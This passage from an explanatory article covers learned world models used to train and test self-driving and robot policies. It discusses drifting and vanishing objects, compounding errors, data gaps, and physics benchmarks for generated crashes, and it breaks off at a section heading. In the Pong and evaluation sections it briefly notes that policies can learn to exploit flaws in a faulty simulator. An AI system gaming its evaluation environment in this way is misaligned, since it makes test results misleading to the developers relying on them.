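# Physical implausibility and rare-event blind spots in driving and robot world models

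## What is a world model, and why are cars and robots tested inside one?

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change in response to an action, such as moving an object or opening a door. In driving and robotics, the prediction is usually video. The model receives a machine's camera footage so far and the action the machine is about to take, then generates the frames the cameras would record next. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions on it before acting.

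Developers train driving and robot software inside world models, and increasingly test it there too. Engineers call the software under test the policy. It turns camera images into steering and braking, or into the movements of a robot arm. The car it controls is the ego vehicle. A test is informative only to the extent that the generated future matches what would have happened on the road or the workbench, and a video generator can depart from reality in ways that a viewer does not notice.

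### What goes in and what comes out

The inputs that steer generation are called conditioning. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a driving world model from the British company Wayve, takes a typical set of them. It represents the ego vehicle's action by its speed and the curvature of its path, and other road users by three-dimensional boxes with a position, a size and a heading. The model also accepts the country, the weather, the time of day, the number and type of lanes, and the state of the traffic lights. It generates up to five synchronised camera streams.

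Some of these inputs are optional. A developer who supplies a box for every car and pedestrian at every moment has scripted the traffic, and the model only has to draw it. Without boxes, the model must also predict where they go. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison run their model both ways and use the version without boxes to test whether it anticipates a crash.

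Robot world models work the same way but take different inputs. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings. The resulting model takes one image from each of four cameras (overhead, side and both wrists) and a planned sequence of robot poses, then predicts the video those cameras would record as the robot moves through the poses.

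### How the frames get made

Most current systems rely on diffusion, a method that turns random noise into video by removing the noise a little at a time. Raw video is too bulky for this, so a separate network compresses it first. In GAIA-2, 24 frames shrink by a factor of 384 into a small grid of numbers, the latents. During training, the developers take the latents *x* of a real recording and blend them with random noise *ε*:

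x_τ = τ·x + (1 − τ)·ε, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network receives the blend, the preceding frames and the conditioning, and learns to predict the difference *x − ε*, which points from the noise towards the real video. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a new video, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts this difference and moves a short way in that direction until it reaches clean latents, which the decoder turns into pictures. The loss contains no term for mass, friction or contact, so any mechanics the model has learned come from recorded videos that obey them.

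Many video generators produce a whole clip at once, so later frames can help to settle earlier ones. This does not suit a test, because the model would need all the actions in advance, and later actions depend on how the policy responds to earlier frames. Developers therefore convert their models to step-by-step, or autoregressive, generation, in which each new stretch of video depends only on what came before. *X-World 1.6* (2026), by the GWM Team at the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes one such conversion. The team first trains a model that can look both forwards and backwards in time, then retrains it to produce seven camera views in blocks of eight frames, with four noise-removal steps per block, using its own finished blocks as the history for the next. One complete run is called a rollout. Soon after a long rollout starts, most of the model's history is video that it generated itself.

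### One braking decision in a closed loop

The simplest way to test a driving policy is open-loop testing, which shows the policy recorded video and compares its choices with those of the human who drove. The policy's choices have no effect on the next frame, so a policy that always brakes a little too softly never gets any closer to the car in front than the human driver did. *ZYT-World* (ZYT AI Team, 2026) notes that open-loop scores do not capture errors that compound through interaction, and gives this as a reason for closed-loop testing, in which the policy's actions change what it observes next.

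A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps into the road 15 metres ahead and the policy brakes at once, the car stops 5 metres short of the pedestrian. If the policy brakes half a second later, the car travels those 5 metres before it starts to slow, and it reaches the pedestrian just as it stops.

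The closed loop runs ten times a second. The world model generates frames that show the pedestrian, and the policy responds with a path that brakes hard. A small program calculates where that braking puts the car a tenth of a second later, which is just under a metre further on, at 9.5 metres per second. The new position goes back to the world model as conditioning, and the model generates the next frames, in which the pedestrian should look slightly larger and be slightly further across. The cycle repeats about twenty times until the car stops. If a policy brakes five cycles late, the world model receives different motions, and the frames should end with an impact or a near miss.

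In a purely generated world, the distance from the car to a pedestrian isn't stored as a number and exists only in the images. The pedestrian has to grow by the right amount from frame to frame, stay in the road, and still be there when the car reaches them. A person or a model must then judge from the video whether a collision took place. The Gemini Robotics Team used human scorers for its eight-second robot rollouts, while other groups use a model that can interpret images.

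The loop works the same way for a robot. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes a world model that turns the policy's actions into predicted frames and a policy that turns those frames into its next actions.

### Three kinds of simulator

Developers of self-driving cars used simulation long before generated video, and they still use the older methods. In a hand-built simulator, such as the open-source urban simulator CARLA, people place every road, vehicle and object in advance, and a physics engine calculates how they move from forces, masses and friction. The distance between a car and a pedestrian is a number in memory, and a simple geometric check detects a collision. In their survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) value simulated scenarios because testers can control and repeat them, including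 rare situations that recorded datasets often lack. Hand-built simulation takes a lot of labour, however. The Gemini Robotics Team point to the work of creating realistic objects, the difficulty of simulating soft things and people, and the months experts spend making the images look enough like real ones.

Reconstruction simulators rebuild a recorded drive in three dimensions and render the scene from wherever the policy takes the car. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting the openpilot driving software, tests its policy in three of these simulators, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. The images are faithful to a real place, at least near the original route, but in the AlpaSim tests the other road users only replay the recording. Wang Liang, chief driving architect at the Chinese company Baidu, gives an example of the problem with replayed traffic in Gasgoo's trade-press report *Is the World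 Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026). If a new software version changes lanes one second earlier than the old one did, real drivers nearby would adjust, but the replayed cars keep to their old paths and the scene becomes unrealistic.

A fully generated simulator, meaning a world model used for testing, can in principle supply both the images and the reactions for places and events that nobody recorded, but it loses guarantees such as consistency over time. According to the ZYT AI Team, if a car returns to a street that has dropped out of the model's limited history, the model generates the street again, and it may not match the original. Hybrid simulators try to recover some of these guarantees. X-World 1.6 can use images of a reconstructed location to guide the static surroundings, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) generates only the camera images inside AlpaSim.

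### Why developers compare policies in generated worlds

When a developer releases a new version of a driving policy, it needs to know whether that version is better than the last, and road tests are a slow way to find out. Yang Ze, who heads Baidu's world model team, said at the event Gasgoo covered that each version drives more than 700,000 kilometres with a human safety driver before it carries passengers. Most of those kilometres are uneventful. Developers cannot schedule the events that matter, such as a child running out or a traffic cone sliding into the lane, and they cannot responsibly stage them with real people. Even after a real crash, they cannot rerun the same moment with the brakes applied earlier.

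Baidu presented a world model called Apollo World in November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026) that the model takes steering, throttle and brake signals and generates camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data frame by frame, while the surrounding cars and pedestrians react to the car being tested. Industry analysts cited in the article put its capacity at up to 100,000 virtual kilometres a day. Those kilometres are as useful for testing as real ones only if the model simulates dangerous situations accurately, and the mileage doesn't show whether it does.

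XPeng uses its world model for a narrower purpose that is easier to check. Its engineers take a recorded case in which the policy went wrong, start the generated run shortly before the event so that the policy has time to respond, and look for the same failure. If it recurs, the case becomes a test for the next version of the policy. Reviewers ran the same policy on the same cases in X-World 1.6 and its predecessor. The newer model reproduced the failure more faithfully in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4%, and less faithfully in 3.6%. The XPeng team notes that these shares compare two simulators and do not give the rate at which either one reproduces a failure. The team also compared the paths that the policy plans from generated video and from the real video. The average distance between their endpoints was 20.9% smaller with the newer model.

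With any simulator, we know the old policy's real outcome because it failed on a real road, but nobody knows how the updated policy would have done there. If the updated policy passes, the update may have fixed the fault, or the model may have generated an easier version of the scene once the car behaved differently.

Robot developers have more chances than car developers to check a world model against reality, since a failed grasp does little harm. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that they still want a substitute for hardware tests because these need machines and people, and a general-purpose robot must be tested across a vast number of combinations of tasks and settings. The Gemini Robotics Team compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and across their whole study they checked a world model's predictions against more than 1,600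 real trials. Under ordinary conditions, the world model ranked the versions accurately by success rate. The team also used it to search for unsafe behaviour that they would not want to discover on hardware. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a human hand. When the team rebuilt the scene with props, the real robot did the same.

Other companies are moving in the same direction. Waymo (2026) simulates rare scenes in a generated world. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions in closed-loop simulation for a policy fine-tuned with Xiaomi's world model. Wayve markets GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, as a test tool. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claim that early simulated tests closely match the company's road results. All of these are developers' accounts of their own systems.

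### Hidden failures and invented ones

A simulator can show a safe outcome for an action that would really have caused a crash, or a crash for an action that would really have been safe. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, the Wisconsin researchers measure these two errors separately. Collision recall is the share of situations that really end in a collision for which the model also generates one. The false collision rate is the share of situations that really end safely for which the model generates a collision. When the model is used to choose between actions, a missed collision makes a dangerous action look safe, and a false collision makes a safe action look dangerous.

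Invented failures can come from the traffic, as when a replayed car drives into an ego vehicle that it would have avoided in reality. They can also come from the images. If generated images differ from what the production cameras record, the policy may misread them and make a mistake it would not make on the road. In the robot study, success rates were lower inside the world model than in reality, and one clip shows an object appearing out of nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The ranking of the policies still held, so the results can be used to choose between versions but not to state how often a robot will fail.

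A simulator can produce the right total number of crashes while missing real ones and adding false ones. If 10 of 10,000 test situations would really end in a crash, a simulator with a collision recall of 50% shows five of them. If its false collision rate is 0.05%, it also generates about five crashes among the 9,990 safe situations. The total of about ten matches the true number, but half of the real crashes are missing and about half of the simulated ones would not have happened.

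An invented crash is also easier to find than a hidden one. An engineer will probably watch the video of an invented crash, and a van that appears from nowhere in the middle of a junction is easy to dismiss. A hidden crash produces an uneventful rollout among thousands of others. Zhang and colleagues warn that a world model's error "can look flawless while being wrong", and that everything trained or certified inside the model inherits it. Agreement with past road results gives only partial protection. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches unfamiliar situations or benefits from a flaw in the simulation.

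## Why do objects vanish, double or drift as a simulated scene runs on?

Many faults in generated video are visible to a careful viewer. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) classifies the faults in driving and robot scenes generated by six models. In one driving clip, a blue car abruptly appears from behind a truck. In another, the truck is deformed. In a third, a car changes heading from one frame to the next while traffic lights float in the air. A robot model was told to take a red object out of a pot and put it on a burner, but in the video it generated, only the lid moves and the pot contains no red object.

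Other faults build up over time. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, lists blurred images, objects that disappear spontaneously and camera views that no longer agree. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WAM-Sim0.1*, divide the gradual faults of driving models into three kinds. In structural drift, the road and background stop matching the real place. In identity drift, a vehicle changes its appearance or even its category. In quality decay, the whole image deteriorates.

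Baraldi and colleagues also scored each model from 1 to 4. Consistency from frame to frame was the weakest or joint weakest category for every model, at 1.8 to 2.2, while agreement with the written prompt reached 3.0 to 3.2. The models drew roughly what the prompt asked for but did not keep it the same across frames. The reviewers expected longer videos to score worse. Panacea, which makes only eight frames, averaged a fairly high 2.6, but MagicDriveDiT, which can make 129 frames and benefits from extra conditioning, had the best average, 2.7. The scores come from two AI raters, and the reviewers consider human judgement more reliable.

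### A car is only a pattern in the pictures

A hand-built simulator keeps a list of objects in memory, so a cyclist who rides behind a parked van reappears on the other side. A purely generated world has no such list, and the cyclist is only a pattern in the recent frames. Once the van hides the cyclist, the newest frames no longer contain that pattern. The model can bring the cyclist back only if the older frames are still in its history and it learned during training to use them this way.

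Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested how long video models keep an object in their predictions after it is hidden. They mainly tested V-JEPA 2, which predicts compressed features of the hidden parts of a clip instead of pictures. They rendered a ball moving along a row, hid its path from a given moment on, and compared the model's prediction for the hidden strip with two versions of the scene, one in which the ball carries on and one in which it is gone. The mid-sized V-JEPA 2's prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes at first, but in none of them a quarter of a second later. A smaller and a larger model did little better.

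The model lost the ball in the prediction step. A simple classifier detected the ball without error from the output of the encoder, the part of the model that compresses the visible video. When Xie and Alanwar applied the same classifier to the predictor's output, it found the ball in only 2% of scenes half a second after a box had closed over it. But the result depends on the set-up. When they also hid most of the rest of the frame, as V-JEPA 2's developers do in training, the mid-sized version kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA, kept a stationary hidden object for more than two seconds but lost one that a moving container carried away.

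The same study shows one way motion freezes. Xie and Alanwar retrained the predictor on natural video, hiding a region from some moment until the end of the clip. The ball then lasted longer in the predictions, but 0.8 seconds after it disappeared, 77% of predictions matched a ball that had stopped where it was last seen, and only 18% matched one that had kept moving. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second takes a second to pass a five-metre van. If a driving model had the same bias, it would predict that the cyclist stops behind the van.

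Objects can also come back in the wrong place. In a test from *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), a ball sits under one of several cups on a turntable. The commercial video generator Seedance 2.5 turned the table correctly, but then lifted the front cup instead of the one covering the ball, and showed the ball under it. If the video had gone on to lift the original cup too, the model could easily have doubled the object by drawing a second ball, because a purely generated scene has no count of its objects. Objects can merge for a related reason. When one car passes close behind another, their patterns touch, and the model has no record of where one ends and the other begins.

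Limited history makes all of this worse. The single-camera version of *NVIDIA OmniDreams* uses only the last 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds of video, plus the first frame of the run. If a cyclist spends a second behind a van, none of the recent frames show them. OmniDreams usually puts the cyclist in the right place anyway, because the simulator around it supplies a box for each road user. But the box does not include details such as the colour of the cyclist's jacket, so a different-looking person can emerge. NVIDIA also trained a variant that often receives no boxes for moving objects, so that developers can insert unusual ones such as animals. In that variant, an object without a box persists only if the model carries it forward from the images.

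Cui and colleagues added something close to an object list to OmniDreams. Their model stores image crops of each road user when it first appears, and later frames cannot overwrite them. Each object's patch of the video exchanges information only with the same object's patch and its stored crops, to keep neighbouring vehicles from blending. Lane maps and reference photographs of the location anchor the background in the same way.

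This reduced drift over runs of about a minute, but the extra inputs made the images less sharp and the traffic less physically plausible, so the team added a further training stage to restore both. The scheme also needs boxes and a track number for every road user, so it doesn't help a model that must predict the traffic's movements itself. Stored crops are never updated, so a car that has just crashed still looks undamaged in the memory.

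*BeyondSight* (2026) describes a driving policy that keeps an explicit list of road users it can't currently see. During a long occlusion, an entry can become outdated, and the policy then reacts to it even though the vehicle has stopped, turned or left. A simulator that kept such a list from its own guesses would have fewer cars vanish but more cars appear where there should be none.

### Small objects count for little in training

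The training loss of a diffusion model is a squared error averaged over the whole video, with no extra weight for important objects, so small objects contribute little to it. In a frame of 1,280 by 704 pixels from a camera with a 120-degree view, a pedestrian 20 metres away covers roughly 9 by 31 pixels, about one part in 3,000 of the image. Blurring or deleting that pedestrian barely changes the loss, while a slight improvement to the sky or the road surface changes it more.

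The video game Pong makes the problem easy to study because the game depends on a small ball. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five game-playing systems that learn by alternating real play with practice inside a world model. They froze each trained world model and ran a separate Pong player inside it that had learned in the real game. All five models produced clear faults within 512-step rollouts.

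In a second test, the researchers trained a new player from scratch inside each frozen model, then had it play 20 games of real Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21.

| World model | Fault in the example rollout | Score of the original player | Score of the player trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Ball disappears | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | Player's paddle disappears | 19.7 | −9.6 |
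| TWISTER | Invalid contact between ball and paddle | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | Ball reverses direction for no reason | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | Model does not respond properly to actions | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the models had supported strong players during training, but new players trained inside them could not learn the game. Lu and colleagues found the same gap beyond Pong, in a test of 26 Atari games. Players trained inside the frozen models scored lower in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The test left out DIAMOND because it would have needed too much computation. Each result comes from a single training run, and the lower scores can't be attributed to vanishing balls alone, since a player can also learn to exploit a faulty simulator.

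The rollouts looked consistent when each system's original player drove its own world model, but faults appeared when an independent player took over. A world model that looks sound with the policy its developers trained it alongside may therefore fail with the next version of that policy, which is the one they want to test.

To check whether the ball had too little weight, Lu and colleagues added a second loss that covers only the ball's pixels:

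L_ball = Σ m_p (x_p − x̂_p)² / Σ m_p

Here *x* is the real image, *x̂* the predicted one, and *m* is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the ball's area removes the effect of its small size. The five world models were retrained on the same recorded play, three times each with and without this term. With the term, players trained on the models' images scored 5.8 points higher for DreamerV3, 8.6 for DIAMOND, 12.0 for TWISTER and 11.7 for Simulus. STORM's score stayed at −21 because its main fault was a poor response to actions, which a sharper ball does not fix.

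Even the best of these players averaged −1.0, far below 21. The method also requires someone to name the important object in advance, which is easy for pedestrians and cyclists but much harder for objects that might fall off a lorry.

### How one small error feeds the next

In ordinary training, the history that a model receives is real video. In a rollout, it is mostly the model's own output. Suppose that the model draws a distant cyclist's rear wheel slightly smeared. The next block of frames starts from the smeared wheel, which looks like nothing in the recordings, so the model continues with something more familiar, such as a patch of road. One block later, the history shows half a cyclist, and an empty lane soon becomes the most natural continuation. In a closed loop the policy may now speed up, which takes the camera to a position that human drivers rarely chose in such a scene, and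 so takes the model further from its training data. (A vehicle that vanishes just before an impact can have a different cause, a shortage of recorded crashes.)

*Pyramid Forcing* (2026), a paper on generating long videos, describes the general pattern: tiny numerical errors pass along the chain, grow faster than in proportion, and push the video away from anything seen in training. *TriTD* (2026) puts this into a formula for models that generate video in blocks. The error in each block has three parts: the model's own error when its history is perfect, an error from the mismatch between training and use, and an error inherited from earlier blocks. Suppose that an error of size *δ* in one block adds up to *Lδ* to the next, *L²δ* to the one after, and so on. Over a rollout of *C* blocks, an error that starts in block *c* then counts with a total weight of

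w_c = 1 + L + L² + … + L^(C−c) = (1 − L^(C−c+1)) / (1 − L).

With ten blocks and *L* = 0.9, an error in the first block counts 6.5 times as much as the same error in the last block. With *L* = 1.1, it counts about 16 times as much. These figures are upper limits in an idealised model, so they show how drift can grow but can't be used to predict how far a given system will drift.

Developers can respond by giving the model a longer history, but that history also contains more of the model's own mistakes. *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that some loss from limited memory is unavoidable and reports a link between that loss and the build-up of errors. According to *Pusa V1.0* (2025), a paper on adapting video generators, theoretical work has found a trade-off in which, past some point, a developer can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

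### Twenty seconds of OmniDreams

NVIDIA measured how fast OmniDreams drifts with the Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD. A recognition network turns each video clip into a list of numbers that describe its content and motion. The metric takes the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of those numbers over a set of real clips (r) and a set of generated ones (g), and computes

FVD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

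A lower FVD means that the generated clips, as a group, resemble real ones more closely. FVD cannot show whether a particular car vanished, and Baraldi and colleagues note that it favours sharp frames over realistic motion. It is still useful for measuring gradual decay. NVIDIA split 20-second rollouts into four windows and compared each with the same set of real videos.

| Training teacher | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
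|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Longer context | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

Both versions had already been trained on their own outputs, which is the best-known remedy and one that XPeng also uses for X-World 1.6. NVIDIA used a method called Self Forcing, in which a larger teacher model supplies corrections that push the whole clip towards real video.

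The method clearly helps over short clips. An off-the-shelf vehicle detector's average precision on the generated frames rose from 0.221 before this stage to 0.400 after it, though NVIDIA credits part of the result to the high-quality videos it selected for this stage. But the corrections for each frame stop at that frame, so training never adjusts an early frame for the damage it does to later ones, even though early errors can do the most harm. The teacher also evaluates only clips of limited length. Beyond that length, the FVD nearly quadrupled within 20 seconds with the short-context teacher.

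The second remedy is a teacher model that handles longer stretches of video. NVIDIA first trained a long-context model that generates all the frames of a clip together, which avoids errors from a rolling history, and then used it as the teacher to continue the training. This lowered the FVD in the last window by about a third, but FVD still rose from each window to the next and ended at 2.8 times its starting value. NVIDIA says that quality stays decent over minutes, but its table covers only the first 20 seconds, and many driving tests last longer.

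The third remedy is to keep the first frame available to the model throughout the run, as a fixed reference for colours and lighting. NVIDIA did not measure its effect separately. The first frame can't help much with a street the car reaches after two turns, or with a van that appeared ten seconds into the run.

Model design also affects the rate of drift. *Orbis 2* (2026) presents a driving model that makes predictions at more than one level. It reports that the model's FVD rises more slowly over a rollout than that of any model it was compared with, including Cosmos 2.5, the family on which NVIDIA built OmniDreams.

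### Gaps in the training data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that most of these failures happen because the model has seen too little of some situations. To test this, they built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recordings (427 hours) from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. Each task comes with a simulator, so they could compare any prediction with what really happens. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

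Hansen and Wang describe three kinds of failure. In the first, the network that compresses the images already redraws the scene incorrectly, for instance by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from training. In the second, the model largely ignores the action and generates a typical future. They detect this by shuffling the actions between examples and checking whether the prediction error rises. The third is an impossible event partway through a rollout, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point.

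The first kind was severe on the ten new tasks. The compression network rebuilt images with a fidelity of 38 decibels on familiar tasks but 17 on new ones (higher is better). Further training on fifty recordings of each new task brought most versions above 35. An existing compression network trained on far more varied video reached 36.6 without extra training.

More data did not always improve task performance. When Hansen and Wang used the model to plan actions on the new tasks, it scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1 before training on any of them. Training on recordings of random actions lowered the score to 0.228, while recordings from an expert policy or from human play raised it to 0.362. The comparison used three attempts per task, so small differences may be noise, but it suggests that the recordings must cover the situations that matter for the task.

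Data coverage is probably a large part of the explanation for hallucination, but the loss and the length of the history matter too. Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly due to data coverage, which is hard to accept in full given the Pong results. Lu and colleagues used the same recorded play for both versions of each model, and the extra loss on the ball alone improved four out of five. V-JEPA 2's predictor also lost a ball that was still present in its encoder's output.

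The study's most practical result for testing is a set of three warning signals that need no labels. The first is how much a predicted frame changes when it is turned into a picture and compressed again. The second is how much the prediction still changes during the last noise-removal steps. The third is how much the results differ when the model generates the same next step several times from different random noise.

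On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with the rollout's actual error was roughly 0.8 in absolute value. A developer could use the signals to discard the stretches of a test drive that look least reliable. The evidence comes from simulated tasks and a fairly small model, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the result holds for real robots. The third signal also misses some errors, since a model that generates the same wrong outcome from every noise sample shows no disagreement.

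## Do generated collisions obey the laws of mechanics?

A generated crash can look convincing even when it breaks the laws of mechanics, unlike a vanished cyclist or a deformed truck. The cars may leave the collision at speeds that no real crash would produce, so some researchers now measure those speeds instead of judging the crash by how it looks.

### Why an impact is hard to generate

Suppose that a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) hits a stationary 2,000 kg car and the two lock together. Their total momentum, which is mass times velocity, stays the same, so the joined cars move off at

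1,500 × 15 / (1,500 + 2,000) = 6.4 metres per second.

Their kinetic energy, ½mv², falls from about 169 kilojoules to 72. More than half of it goes into bending metal and into heat.

The impact takes roughly a tenth of a second, or three frames at 30 frames per second. The moving car loses 8.6 metres per second in that time, about 17 times the rate of the hard braking in the earlier pedestrian example. For most of a drive, a generator can predict the next frame well by continuing the motion in the last few, but this fails at an impact. *PhysRVG*, a 2026 method for training video generators, finds collisions by marking the moments when an object's acceleration jumps.

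The two cars also push on each other with equal force, so the heavier car must gain as much momentum as the lighter one loses. Their speeds after the collision depend on mass, which a picture shows only indirectly. If the stationary vehicle were a 12-tonne lorry, the two would move off at 1.7 metres per second.

Mechanics allows a range of outcomes. Cars that bounce apart lose less energy than cars that lock together. In a perfect bounce, the stationary car would leave at 12.9 metres per second and the other would roll backwards at 2.1 metres per second. Real straight-line crashes between these two cars fall between a perfect bounce and locking together.

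### Measuring a crash from video

*A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks generated crashes against the laws of mechanics. Its benchmark, CrashTwin, contains about 25,600 simulated crashes and 12,600 real ones. The simulated crashes were made in CARLA and follow seven kinds of intersection collision in US accident statistics. In each simulation, two cars approach each other at 25 to 50 km/h while a third car follows, carrying the camera. The real crashes come from online dashcam and traffic-camera videos. The team held back 300 simulated and 44 real crashes for testing and used the rest for training.

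To check momentum, they need each car's speed in metres per second, and a generated video contains only pixels. They recover the speeds in stages:

1. A tracking network draws a 3D box around each of the two colliding cars in every frame.
2. A segmentation network outlines the cars, which lets the program rejoin tracks that break off when the cars blur or hide each other.
3. A depth network estimates how far away each car is in metres.
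4. Another program estimates the camera's own movement, so that the cars' positions refer to the road.
5. A Kalman filter, a standard smoothing method, removes jitter from the paths.

The program then finds the first moment at which the cars come close enough to count as touching. It compares their motion in the five frames before that moment with the five frames after, which is a quarter of a second on each side. The first score, the momentum residual, is the change in total momentum as a share of the momentum that the cars brought into the crash:

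J_p = ‖Σ m_i v_i⁺ − Σ m_i v_i⁻‖ / Σ m_i ‖v_i⁻‖

Here *m* is a car's mass, *v* its velocity, and the minus and plus signs mark the moments before and after impact. The masses come from the simulator or, for real clips, from typical values for the type of vehicle. The angular residual compares rotation about the contact point *c*:

H = Σ [I_i ω_i + m_i (r_i − c) × v_i],  J_H = |H⁺ − H⁻| / (|H⁻| + ε)

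*I* is a car's resistance to turning, *ω* its rate of turn and *r* its position, while *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. The energy score rises only if the cars gain kinetic energy, *E* = ½ Σ m_i ‖v_i‖², and the team caps it at 1:

J_E = max(0, (E⁺ − E⁻) / E⁻)

The ideal value for all three is zero. The table gives the team's averages. The closed commercial models (Hailuo, Seedance and Veo) were tested on a smaller set of 116 crashes because of usage limits. The reference row gives results from the same procedure applied to the original crash videos.

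| Video source | Momentum | Angular | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Seedance V1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Wan 2.1-14B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-2B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Wan 2.2-5B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SkyReel-1.3B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-2B after crash training | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
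| Original crash videos | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Videos from every generator score far worse on physics than the original videos. In one Veo clip, two vehicles almost stop at impact and then speed up again. In a Seedance clip, a police car looks the same throughout but reverses its spin after contact. Such faults barely affect a measure of picture quality. In a separate test, ten graduate students chose the more realistic crash from pairs of generated ones, and the physics scores matched their choices better than the usual visual scores did.

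### How much of the score is about mechanics?

If the two cars never touch, the momentum and energy formulas don't apply, so Chen and colleagues assign the clip a fixed penalty of 1.0 on all three scores. In the two-car example, the rules give the following results for videos measured without error.

| What the generated video shows | Momentum residual | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|
| The cars lock together at 6.4 m/s | 0 | 0 |
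| The moving car stops dead and the other stays still | 1.0 | 0 |
| The moving car stops and the other leaves at 15 m/s | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The moving car passes straight through the other | 0 | 0 |
| The cars never come near each other | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty for missing collisions probably accounts for most of the differences between generators. SkyReel's energy score is 0.95. If every clip contained a collision, kinetic energy would have to double or nearly double in almost every crash to produce that average. If instead the clips with contact scored as well as the original videos and all the others received the penalty, about 93% of SkyReel's clips would have to lack a collision to match its average on each of the three scores. For Cosmos-Predict2-14B, the three figures are 54%, 56% and 47%.

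A check on tyre friction, which Chen and colleagues ran for another purpose, fits this reading. Subtracting the largest momentum change that the tyres could have caused lowered the momentum residual by 0.117 for Cosmos-Predict2-14B but by only 0.013 for SkyReel, as expected if few of SkyReel's clips contained a collision. They concluded that friction explains only a limited part of the momentum violations. The estimate of missing collisions is rough, but it suggests that the models' ranking depends at least as much on whether they generate the crash as on how well the crash obeys mechanics.

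The opposite mistake is also possible, because the rule for contact is loose. It counts two cars as touching when the distance between their centres is less than 1.2 times the sum of their half-diagonals. For two ordinary cars 4.5 metres long, that threshold is about 6 metres, so cars passing in neighbouring lanes, about 3.5 metres apart, count as touching. A model that turns a crash into a near miss can therefore score close to zero, since neither car changes speed.

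A car that drives straight through another still conserves momentum, angular momentum and energy, so conservation tests cannot catch this error. Models do make this error, as in one CrashTwin example where a van passes through another vehicle without pushing it sideways. Two further CrashTwin scores track whether each car keeps its identity and appearance, and they might change if the images of the cars merge, but none of the scores measures whether two solid bodies overlap.

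Measurement error is also large. On simulated crashes, where the true speeds are known, a vehicle's reconstructed speed is off by 4.1 metres per second on average and the distance between the cars by 3.1 metres. For comparison, a car at 15 metres per second travels 3.75 metres in a quarter of a second. The scores are ratios, so an error in overall scale cancels out, but errors that differ between the cars or change during the crash do not. Reconstruction raises the momentum residual of simulated crashes from a true value of 0.08 to 0.27, and their energy score from 0 to 0.21. A flawless generator would therefore get a momentum residual of around 0.3, like the original videos.

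Despite this error, the scores can rank models that are far apart. The uncertainty of a momentum average is about ±0.04, and the typical gap between models is 0.10. The order hardly changes when the team uses windows of three or seven frames instead of five. The scores can't separate Wan 2.2-5B from Cosmos-Predict2-2B, whose momentum residuals differ by 0.001. The confidence interval also doesn't account for the possibility that the reconstruction works less well on a distorted generated car than on a real one.

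Chen and colleagues trained the smaller Cosmos model further on crash videos from CrashTwin, with extra objectives for smooth motion, rigid shapes, momentum and energy. Its momentum residual fell from 0.89 to 0.65, slightly better than that of the model seven times its size. By the same rough calculation, the share of clips without a collision fell from over 80% to between 40% and 50%, so the model may mostly have learned to make the cars collide. The 300 simulated test crashes belong to the same seven types as the simulated training crashes, so the improvement may be smaller for other types, such as a motorway pile-up.

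### When someone else supplies the motion

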